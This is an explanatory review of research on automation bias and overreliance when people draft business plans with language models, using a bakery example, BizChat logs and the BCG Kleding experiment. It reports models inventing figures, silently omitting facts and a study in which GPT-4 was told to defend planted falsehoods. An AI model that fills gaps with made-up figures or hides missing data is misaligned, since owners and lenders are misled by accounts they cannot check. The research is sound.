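# Automation bias and overreliance when professionals use large language models to draft business plans

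## What automation bias and overreliance are, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary information. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in pilots of highly automated aircraft. It is now also a concern when people write business plans with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to write answers and documents on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A founder, consultant or executive can have a complete draft within minutes, but needs longer to decide how much of it to accept.

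A hypothetical bakery owner wants a bank loan for a second shop. She gives an LLM her accounts and a short description of her plan, and it writes a twelve-page draft with a market description, a list of competitors, a rent estimate and a three-year sales forecast. The draft puts the rent at $2,000 a month, although landlords on that street charge $3,000. It leaves out a permit that the new ovens will require. It also recommends opening an hour earlier, which would increase her profit. The owner keeps the rent figure, never thinks of the permit, and deletes the recommendation to open earlier because she dislikes the idea.

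She made a commission error when she kept the rent figure, because she acted on wrong advice that a call to a letting agent would have corrected. Missing the permit was an omission error, a failure to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, but only if she would have remembered the permit when writing the plan herself. Trained professionals make such errors too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had made up.

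Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or relying on AI beyond what it does well. It is an act, usually unintended, while automation bias is a tendency that may cause it. Other things, such as a deadline, may also cause it. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting AI output that is right. A person who accepts output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong shows appropriate reliance. Hardly anyone does this every time, so researchers try to measure how far people fall short and whether they rely on AI too much or too little.

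### The aviation research

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in cockpits with computer displays. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or mental shortcut, saves pilots effort and usually works because automated aids are mostly right.

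*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. This comparison separates automation bias from inattention, because the events and the screen were the same for everyone. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, 23.1% followed all six,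 and only one student followed none.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. In nearly every study of overreliance, researchers deliberately give people more wrong advice than they would normally meet, to have errors to count. A high error rate on those cases therefore does not mean that people would do better without the aid.

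In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found no significant difference in errors between two-person crews and people who worked alone.

Parasuraman and Riley used the word "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought automation bias together with complacency, a lapse in monitoring that sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A bakery owner who reviews her draft between customers is in roughly that situation. Lee and See (2004) added the idea that trust should fit what a machine can do. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. The task matters for LLMs because the same model may describe a market well and be very unreliable on local rents.

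### Two ratios for single decisions

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of a person's final answers that match the machine's, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. It is a poor guide because it also counts answers the person would have given anyway. For example, an owner who already expected to pay $2,000 in rent agrees with a draft that gives the same figure, but has not relied on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, reports that researchers still often treat appropriate reliance as merely adopting AI advice.

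*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) introduced a better method, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues developed in more detail in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The researchers exclude every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also explains. This leaves the disagreements in which one side was right.

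In an invented example, a bank analyst answers yes-or-no questions about loan applications, such as whether a stated break-even point follows from the stated costs. The bank knows the right answers. The analyst and the AI disagree on 60 questions, and the AI is right on 40 of them.

| First answer | AI advice | What the analyst does | Name of the outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance | 30 |
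| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Underreliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance | 12 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice:

30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right resists wrong advice:

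8 / (8 + 12) = 0.40

The overreliance rate is 1 minus the second ratio (1 − 0.40), or 60%. The underreliance rate is 1 minus the first ratio (1 − 0.75), or 25%. With perfect reliance, both ratios would be 1.

Merging the ratios into one number hides how well a person tells good advice from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* also defines a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For this analyst it is 42 of 60, or 0.70. A colleague who accepted all 40 pieces of correct advice and just 2 of the 20 wrong ones would have the same switch fraction, but would end with 58 right answers out of 60, compared with the analyst's 38.

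The analyst got 38 answers right with the AI's advice, while the AI alone got 40. Although she corrected 30 of her own mistakes, she would have done slightly better by accepting all of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when a person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so her reliance does not meet their standard.

In one experiment, 200 people online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier much simpler than an LLM. Half of the advice was wrong by design. Participants who received only the advice ignored about 70% of the advice that would have corrected them (a relative AI reliance of 0.30) and accepted about 28% of the advice that misled them (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Underreliance was the larger failure, which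 is a reason to report both ratios even when the main concern is overreliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a reason not to read an overreliance rate as a measure of gullibility. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. Its alternative separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell one situation from another, and compares real people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task.

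The bank analyst shows why the separation is needed. Suppose she cannot tell the 20 wrong pieces of advice from the 40 right ones. Her best policy is to accept all 60, because she will be right 40 times. Her overreliance rate would be 100%, even though her reasoning was sound. She lacks information, and telling her to be more suspicious would only make her results worse. Schemmer and colleagues agree that when errors have no pattern, people should follow whichever does better on average, the human or the machine. Judging case by case helps only where a person can learn to recognise the errors. The bakery owner can do that for rents on her own street, but probably not for the price of flour in three years.

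### Why a drafted plan does not fit the ratios

Both ratios require the person's own first answer, which often doesn't exist when an LLM drafts a business plan. The bakery owner asked for a sales forecast because she did not have one, so researchers cannot tell whether she would have been right on her own, and they need to know this to sort her decisions into the rows of the table. They could make her write a forecast before she sees the draft, but this is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept AI output, and it would change the behaviour the researchers want to observe. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people use LLMs in rounds of prompting and revision, and that the influence reaches framing and wording as well as explicit suggestions. The problem therefore grows as the work goes on, because after a few rounds the text is partly the owner's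 and partly the model's.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a measure that does not require a first answer from participants. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for them, along with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and only those who claimed to know the solution at once gave their own answer beforehand. The researchers then calculated false trust, the share of the answers a person judged correct that were wrong. Participants who saw only the LLM's answer judged 57.3% of the answers correct, and 47.3% of those were wrong, compared with the 50% expected if they had accepted answers at random.

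False trust and the overreliance rate are easy to confuse but can differ widely. False trust is the share of all claims that are wrong and accepted, while the overreliance rate is the share of wrong claims that are accepted. If a plan contains 50 checkable claims, 5 of them wrong, and the owner accepts them all, her false trust is 10% (5 of 50) but her overreliance rate is 100% (5 of 5). Low false trust may therefore reflect a good model and a careless reader. The overreliance rate is more useful to someone about to sign a loan application.

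Overreliance is hard to measure in a long business plan. A twelve-page plan contains many claims, some right, some wrong and some that are matters of taste. The owner may accept the idea of a second shop, reject the location and copy an incorrect rent. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to interpret a user who agrees with an LLM's argument but does not follow its recommendation, or who does the reverse. Counting accepted and rejected advice does not answer that question. The claims in a plan also depend on one another. An incorrect rent carries through to the monthly costs, then the break-even date, then the size of the loan, and researchers must decide whether to count this as one accepted error or four.

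For single figures, researchers can use a measure called weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves from their own estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the owner expected 200 customers a day, the draft forecast 300, and she settled on 275, her weight of advice is 0.75. The measure can be used even when a figure is neither simply right nor simply wrong. However, it requires a first estimate from the owner, and researchers cannot tell whether she was right to change it until the shop has been open for some time.

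When a task has no answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by results, so that a person overrelied if they relied on the LLM and did not achieve what they wanted. They add that the consequences of planning tasks may take days or weeks to appear. For a business plan the wait may be years, since a sales forecast for the third year can't be checked until that year ends. Even then, the result is an unreliable guide to whether the owner overrelied. A bakery could fail because the council closed the road outside, and judging by results alone would wrongly count its owner's sensible use of the LLM as overreliance. The same method would miss overreliance if the bakery prospered despite a bad forecast.

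### Planted errors, interaction logs and expert ratings

Since the ratios do not carry over, researchers who study longer documents use substitutes. One is to put known falsehoods into the LLM's output and count how many remain in the user's final text. The researcher needs no answer key for the whole document, because they wrote the falsehoods and check nothing else. The method detects commission errors well. To detect an omission error, the researcher would have to remove something the plan needs, such as the bakery's permit, and see whether the user notices. The method still cannot test forecasts, except those that contain a plain arithmetic mistake or contradict a known fact.

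Interaction logs record what people copy, how long they pause, and whether they open a source while they work. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose edit distance, a count of the changes that separate one text from another, to measure how much of a draft a user kept. Edit distance alone is weak evidence of overreliance, because an owner who checks every line and finds nothing to correct leaves the same text as one who never read it. Recording searches and clicks on sources as well as edits can help tell these two cases apart.

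Experienced lenders or investors can score the finished plan, ideally alongside plans that people wrote without AI. They can judge things that a list of planted errors can't cover, such as whether the hiring plan suits the strategy. But a high score may mean that the owner repaired a bad draft or left a good one alone, so researchers have to infer reliance by comparing the plans.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, combined planted errors with detailed logs and, in one task, used an expert answer as a benchmark. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities and with an average age of 22, worked with GPT-4 on three 15-minute tasks. The researchers instructed the model to present specific falsehoods and to defend them with plausible reasons if asked.

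In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the LLM and once without it. The LLM gave them a distorted version of the expert ranking, and the score was the difference between their results with and without its help. In a second task, participants summarised a 700-word scientific article. The LLM's version contained 11 altered details, such as sneezing flushing out cells instead of particulates. In the third task, planning a trip to Copenhagen, the researchers planted 20 falsehoods that a web search could expose, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city. The score for the summary and the trip was the share of planted falsehoods that remained in the final text.

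Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. They cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar sequences. They kept the 54 of 154 groups whose overreliance scores were consistent in test data. Of these, 18 were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. From these they identified five behaviours.

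Heavy copying was the clearest sign of overreliance. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, without changing the text. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Editing differed similarly in the summaries. Some participants scrolled quickly to a prominent spot on the page and inserted a long block of text, while more careful ones placed the cursor at particular words and changed them.

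Reading the task before turning to the model was associated with low overreliance in the summary and trip tasks, and never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. Several of the people who did this said they had a rough outline in mind before they used the LLM. In the quiz, how often participants went back to the model's answer mattered. Some consulted it for each item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds, while others read it once and finished the ranking by themselves.

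The last behaviour suggests that doubt may not protect users. Nine participants in the quiz paused for a long time and typed and retyped a follow-up question, but still showed high overreliance. One participant discussed a disagreement with the model and reported that "it convinced me". However, GPT-4 was instructed to defend its falsehoods, so this is evidence that a persistently wrong model can mislead a doubtful user, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary model would.

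Planning the trip is the closest of the three tasks to writing a business plan. Its places, prices and opening times resemble the competitors, rents and fees in the bakery's draft, and a reader can look them all up. But a trip plan has no sales forecast, and errors in an imaginary trip don't lose anyone money. The time limit also makes copying harder to interpret, because the researchers set the tasks so that participants would need the LLM to finish, and they concede that hasty copying may have been sensible time management. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but its age matters less here than in most experiments because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

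The scores also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues scored the trip plan by dividing the number of falsehoods left in it by the 20 they had planted, so a participant who wrote a very short itinerary could score well without checking anything. They also used GPT-4 to find the falsehoods in the itineraries. The quiz scores are relative to the other participants, so 0.5 means that someone was halfway between the least and the most affected person, not that they accepted half of the errors. The study is good evidence that certain habits are associated with accepting false statements, but it does not provide a rate that applies to people who write business plans.

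### Stated trust and behaviour

Trust and reliance are different things, so asking people how far they trust an LLM can't replace planting errors and logging keystrokes, though it would be much easier. Schemmer and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you could be harmed. Reliance is what a person then does. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice as the best on offer, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on machines to save time and reduce their workload, whatever they think of the output.

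Skitka's students are the clearest example of people relying on an aid more than their stated opinion of it would suggest. The aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but when the experimenters asked afterwards, the students estimated about 82% on average. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have classed them as sceptics, even though the students had followed the aid's wrong instructions in roughly two-thirds of the cases in which the instruments contradicted them.

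The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A general question about trust does not measure this belief about whose job it is to check. Surveys of how much executives trust AI have the same limitation, because they record an attitude and cannot by themselves establish how many wrong proposals those executives accept.

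## How an LLM drafts a business plan and what users do with the draft

BizChat is a free web application that uses OpenAI's models to draft business plans for small businesses. *BizChat* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2025) describes the first design. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) reports what people did with a newer version that the same researchers ran in Pittsburgh. The two papers show where errors can enter a plan and where the owner has a chance to catch them.

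### From a website to a draft

Suppose the bakery owner uses BizChat to plan her second shop. She types in her website's address, and the program collects the site's pages. An LLM (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first design, GPT-4 in Pittsburgh) then extracts facts about the business into a record with fields such as target market and products. Every field starts with a marker that means "not found", which the LLM replaces when it finds an entry.

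If the website still shows last year's prices, the record now contains those outdated prices. The LLM can also misread a page. BizChat next asks the owner only about fields that are still empty, so it skips any field that already has a wrong entry, even though asking might have exposed the error.

One LLM generates chat questions to fill the empty fields, and another extracts facts from the owner's replies and adds them to the record. An owner who is unsure can click "Not sure? Click for some ideas" and choose a suggested answer. For example, the bakery owner may not know who her customers on the new street would be. If she clicks a suggestion such as "young professionals", it enters the record in the same form as something she knows, and nothing in the published design marks it as a guess.

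BizChat can start writing once the record has a name, a mission, a target market, one product with a reason to buy it, and a basic marketing and sales strategy. It doesn't require details of rent, wages or permits, so it can write a plan without information about the business's costs. The owner also states the plan's purpose, such as a loan application, and can watch a video about business plans while waiting.

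GPT-4 Turbo then writes each section in a separate request, which takes about 8 to 15 seconds. Each request contains only the part of the record needed for that section, along with examples from sample plans of the US Small Business Administration, a federal agency. This keeps the wait short, but the sections can contradict each other. For example, the marketing section might be based on 300 customers a day and the financial section on 200. A model could also fill a gap with a figure like those in the samples, or omit something the owner said. Romero Lauro and colleagues note that LLMs often lose details when summarising, and propose checking whether the details owners give in the chat appear in the finished plan.

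The owner now sees her draft in a text editor with a chat assistant beside it. The assistant proposes changes, and when she clicks "Apply" the program inserts the new text and highlights it. Clicking takes less effort than writing a paragraph, or even reading one. If a change updates the rent in one section, the old figure may remain in another.

BizChat also offers sample plans for comparison and a list of questions to take to a human expert. The researchers deliberately left out automatic quality scores and asked their community partners to review the plans instead. A later version has an evaluation module (see the section on source links, confidence marks and forced pauses). The researchers clearly expected mistakes: in each paper's walkthrough, an invented business owner reads the draft and finds an error in the executive summary.

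### What users did in Pittsburgh

The real users changed very little in their drafts. Between January and August 2025, the researchers held four workshops at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace that offers shared equipment and business support. Of the 48 people who used BizChat in that period, 18 declined to share their data. The logs cover the other 30, of whom 21 came through the workshops and nine through word of mouth. The researchers changed what BizChat recorded during the study, so most of the figures cover fewer than 30 users. They also interviewed ten people, two of whom support entrepreneurs for a living.

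| What the logs recorded | Users counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the opening chat | 13 | Average 6.54, median 7, maximum 12 |
| Clicks for suggested answers | The active users among these 13 | Average 3.27 |
| Length of a session | 26 | Average 32 minutes |
| Text edits after the first draft | 20 | Average 0.77 |
| Suggestions applied after the first draft | 20 | Average 0.77 |

The averages of 0.77 can't be quite right for 20 people, since 15 edits would give 0.75 and 16 would give 0.80. The group may have been smaller than the paper states, because 10 edits among 13 people would give 0.77. Either way, users averaged less than one edit and less than one applied suggestion each.

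The owners asked for suggested answers about half as often as they replied in the chat. Romero Lauro and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions helped people put their ideas into words. That may be so, but the logs don't show whether an owner recognised her own idea in a suggestion or had none and accepted the one offered.

One interviewee, a consultant who advises very small businesses and nonprofits, worried that BizChat might make something up when it can't find the information on a website. "It sounds compelling, so people are not going to challenge it," she said. The study did not test her prediction. Some workshop participants did challenge the output when they noticed incorrect product descriptions and market analyses that did not match their customers, and their groups then discussed how accurate AI is. But these errors were about their own businesses, which owners are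 best placed to spot. An invented figure for the size of the local cake market would be much harder to notice.

The interviewees also described benefits. Two had each spent six months on an earlier plan, and now had a draft in an hour or less. One of them, a jewelry and apparel designer, used hers to win a place at a major international fashion event. A woman with ADHD said that she found getting started hardest, and that the tool had given her a starting point. The founders of a training workshop for neurodivergent people were glad to see their ideas in business language, which they did not speak. A man who runs a nuisance control business had been afraid that lenders would reject his plan and steal it, but he was less anxious about sharing a document that had taken him an hour.

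Answering BizChat's opening questions seems to have been useful in itself. The consultant thought people who got through them might learn something important, perhaps that they did not want to start a business at all. BizChat skipped the questions for a designer with fifteen years' experience, because his website already contained enough information, and produced a complete plan at once. He had come to the workshop to think about what could go wrong in his business, and he warned that people feel less ownership of something that comes too easily.

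Romero Lauro and colleagues suggest that many users settled for "good enough" output. The small number of edits is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the logs record only what happened inside BizChat and users did some of the work elsewhere. A friend helped the jewelry designer put together her financial projections, and another participant met a fellow user every two weeks to refine their plans. Owners who had answered seven questions before getting a draft may also have had less to change, since their answers had already shaped it.

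The researchers did not formally evaluate the plans, so nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained, and the low number of edits has the same weakness as edit distance. To measure overreliance, they would have needed to check the statements in the plans that people finally sent to lenders. The setting also limits how far the figures apply to other users, since a member of the research team was in the room to help and the workshops presented every plan as a draft that needed more work.

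### Why polish is a poor guide to soundness

When a business plan took six months to write, a lender could take polished writing as a sign that someone had probably spent time on the numbers too. Polished writing from an LLM is not such a sign, because the LLM writes as fluently about a rent it made up as about one the owner supplied.

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, showed how well a plan can score when its writer knows almost nothing about the company. They took ten applications to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5 each founder's description of the problem the startup wanted to solve and had it write the rest of the application, covering the solution, the market and the strategy for reaching customers. They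 also used an LLM to correct the spelling and grammar in the founders' versions, so that writing errors would not decide the result.

In February 2024, 250 people in the United States with investment experience scored the ten plans. Each saw either the founder's or GPT-3.5's version of a plan, chosen at random and unlabeled. They scored the GPT-3.5 versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a small difference. They recommended 57% of the founders' versions for the accelerator and the GPT-3.5 versions 5 percentage points more often. They rated their likelihood of investing at an average of 46.7 out of 100 for the founders' versions and about 2.5 points higher for the GPT-3.5 versions.

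GPT-3.5's average score was 0.29 standard deviations higher than that of founders the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than that of founders it had accepted.

The evaluators were not necessarily fooled, since GPT-3.5's plans may have contained better ideas than the weaker applicants' plans. The evaluators preferred GPT-3.5's plans for their execution and viability as well as their writing. They could also tell good applications from bad ones, since they scored the accepted founders' plans well above the rejected ones. But none of their scores measured whether the statements in a plan were true. GPT-3.5 had no information about the startup beyond what the founder had written about the problem, so experienced investors gave good marks to a solution that nobody at the company had proposed.

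In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 138 entries to a business school's startup competition on the ten criteria that the human judges had used, such as the team, the finances and the market opportunity. Three to five judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young companies), had scored each entry. The correlation between GPT-3.5's average scores and the judges' was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. Agreement was closest on the finances and weakest on how innovative the idea was.

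On another measure, GPT-3.5 agreed with the judges' average (0.51) more than individual judges agreed with one another (0.25). This comparison favours the model, because averaging several judges removes much of their disagreement.

These results only partly support having an LLM score a founder's draft before she sends it to a bank. Csaszar and colleagues measured the model's agreement with judges and did not track whether the companies succeeded. The judges and the model may also both give extra credit for confident, well-organised text, which would explain part of their agreement.

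GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but good presentation and good analysis do not always go together in much newer models either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tests them on producing business documents such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis but lower for presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led every model. A manager who chose the better-looking document would have chosen the weaker analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved on both measures a month later, but its rating rose more for presentation (293 points) than for analysis (120 points), according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

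### Strategy advice that follows buzzwords

A plan can get details such as rent and permits right and still recommend the wrong strategy. Csaszar and colleagues raised the possibility that LLMs, which learn from past text, would reproduce conventional strategies and miss what is particular to a company. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published evidence of something similar in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, after asking various LLMs for guidance on workplace problems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models tended to give the answer that best matched current buzzwords, even when another answer suited the situation better. The researchers called this kind of advice "trendslop" and compared an LLM to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant".

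Giving the model a detailed description of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to a summary of the study, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. That is a problem for tools like BizChat, which are built around collecting such details. The summary also advises executives to be suspicious when a model recommends a mixture of strategies, and to work out the risks and benefits of each option separately. For example, a bakery owner who asks whether to compete on price or quality, and reads that she should do both, still has to make the decision.

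Trendslop is hard to recognise in a single plan. Advice to stand out through quality and local partnerships sounds sensible for a bakery. It looks suspicious only when the hardware store and the car wash on the same street get the same advice, but the bakery owner never sees their plans. Planting false statements in a draft works for rents and permits, but it would not measure how readily people accept trendslop, which need not contain any false statements.

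It may also explain how GPT-3.5's plans could do well with investors. The evaluators saw one version of each plan, so they could not tell whether the model would have offered the same strategy to every founder with that problem. Even a well-written strategy is worth less to each competitor if they all share it.

Romasanta and colleagues tested the models' advice but did not measure how many managers follow it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent work with similar results, in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors, adapt to change and set a company apart from its rivals.

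### How often current models guess and leave things out

The bakery's original draft included an invented rent figure and left out a permit. Tests from autumn 2026 show that current models still make both kinds of error, although none of the tests used business plans.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in business, law, health and other fields. A model can decline to answer, and the firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have done so:

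wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon guessed far less, with rates of 11% and 4%.

The rate's calculation leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The rate is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be used to work out how many wrong answers a model gave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon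 had a net score of 54, which together with its 11% rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude answered more questions correctly but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

Which of the two models is better for drafting a plan depends on how the owner checks the draft. If she checks every figure, she may prefer the model with broader knowledge. If she checks only what looks unfinished, she will ask the letting agent about the rent if the model left it blank, but not if the model invented a figure.

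These rates do not measure the share of false statements in a business plan, because the questions are difficult and test recall, whereas a planning tool may have the owner's accounts or a web search to draw on. Artificial Analysis reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. It then removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November does not mean that OpenAI's models had become worse.

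There is less evidence on omissions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version in a test with questions about software code because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

Omissions could do serious harm in a business plan. If a model could not open the bakery's accounts and wrote the sales forecast anyway, without mentioning the problem, the owner would have a complete table of figures and no reason to suspect that they were not based on her own sales.

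## How often people follow wrong AI advice on business decisions

A made-up rent figure in a business plan harms the bakery owner only if she acts on it, for example by signing a lease. Researchers have run three experiments to study how often people act on bad advice. They gave consultants a case that GPT-4 got wrong, asked executives to forecast a share price with ChatGPT's help, and gave small business owners an AI adviser while tracking their profits. Only the executives answered the question on their own before getting advice, so researchers cannot calculate a true overreliance rate from the other two experiments.

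### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in a randomised experiment with GPT-4. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published the final analysis, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026, but the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. They were early in their careers and made up about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. They had good reason to try hard, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and the firm commended the top 20% to their supervisors.

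Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. Of the 758 consultants, 385 developed a new product and the other 373 solved a business case.

The case concerned a fictional company, Kleding, with one brand each for men, women and children. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant and which brand was the right choice. Given the instructions, the data and the interviews, GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand. The researchers had tested and adjusted the case several times to ensure this. A consultant could still find the right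 brand by reading the interviews closely or by getting GPT-4 to reason through the problem more carefully.

| Kleding case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The share of right answers was 19 percentage points lower in the two GPT-4 groups combined than in the group without AI. BCG reports the same result as a 23% drop, relative to the 84.5% of answers that were right without AI.

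The overview group's result is the most surprising, because BCG had shown these consultants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and had warned them not to rely on it heavily for such tasks. However, the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, so it is less certain than the harm from GPT-4 itself.

The shares of wrong answers are not overreliance rates, since 15.5% of the consultants without AI also chose the wrong brand. But they allow a rough minimum. Because the researchers formed the groups at random, about 84.5% of each group would have found the right brand unaided. In the group with GPT-4 alone, the share was 13.9 points lower:

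13.9 / 84.5 = 0.16

In the overview group it was 24.5 points lower:

24.5 / 84.5 = 0.29

Among consultants who would have been right on their own, at least 16% were wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% were in the overview group. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 also helped some consultants who would have been wrong, because those gains would offset some of the losses.

Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. Among the recommendations that named the wrong brand, those from consultants with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those from consultants without it. A senior partner comparing the two would have been more likely to believe the one written with AI. The consultants seem to have been persuaded too, as many told BCG informally that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

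GPT-4 greatly helped the consultants who developed a new product. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, including segmenting the market and writing a press release. This is close to what a founder does when drafting a business plan. Consultants with GPT-4 alone scored 30% higher for quality than those without AI, and those who also had the overview scored 34% higher. Both groups also finished more of the steps and reached the last one sooner, by 23 and 19 minutes respectively.

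Accepting GPT-4's output was usually right on this task. BCG found that consultants' final text tended to be worse the further it departed from GPT-4's draft. But the ideas of the consultants who used GPT-4 were 41% less varied as a group.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The shoe launch and the Kleding case both looked like ordinary consulting work, and nothing in the assignment indicated which one GPT-4 would get wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's excellent performance on neighbouring tasks can contribute to such losses. The experiment could not test this, because no consultant saw GPT-4 do well on the shoe launch before working on the Kleding case.

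The researchers used a single case, which is a narrow basis for a general rate, and they picked one that GPT-4 would fail. The result therefore shows what consultants did when the advice was wrong, not how often it is wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier ones could not. If a current model solved the Kleding case, its users would avoid that mistake but could still follow its other wrong advice.

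### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

The Kleding consultants had the answer in their files, but nobody can look up next month's share price. In an experiment that *Harvard Business Review* published in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to ask ChatGPT about it without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

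In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, a report for the technology news site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2025) writes that the executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's had improved. Çelebi does not report how much accuracy changed in either group.

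The researchers measured confidence by counting forecasts with decimals, assuming that someone who predicts a price to the cent is too sure of it. Such forecasts became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to colleagues. This is a weak measure, because an executive who copied a figure from ChatGPT would have copied its decimals even if she was unsure of it.

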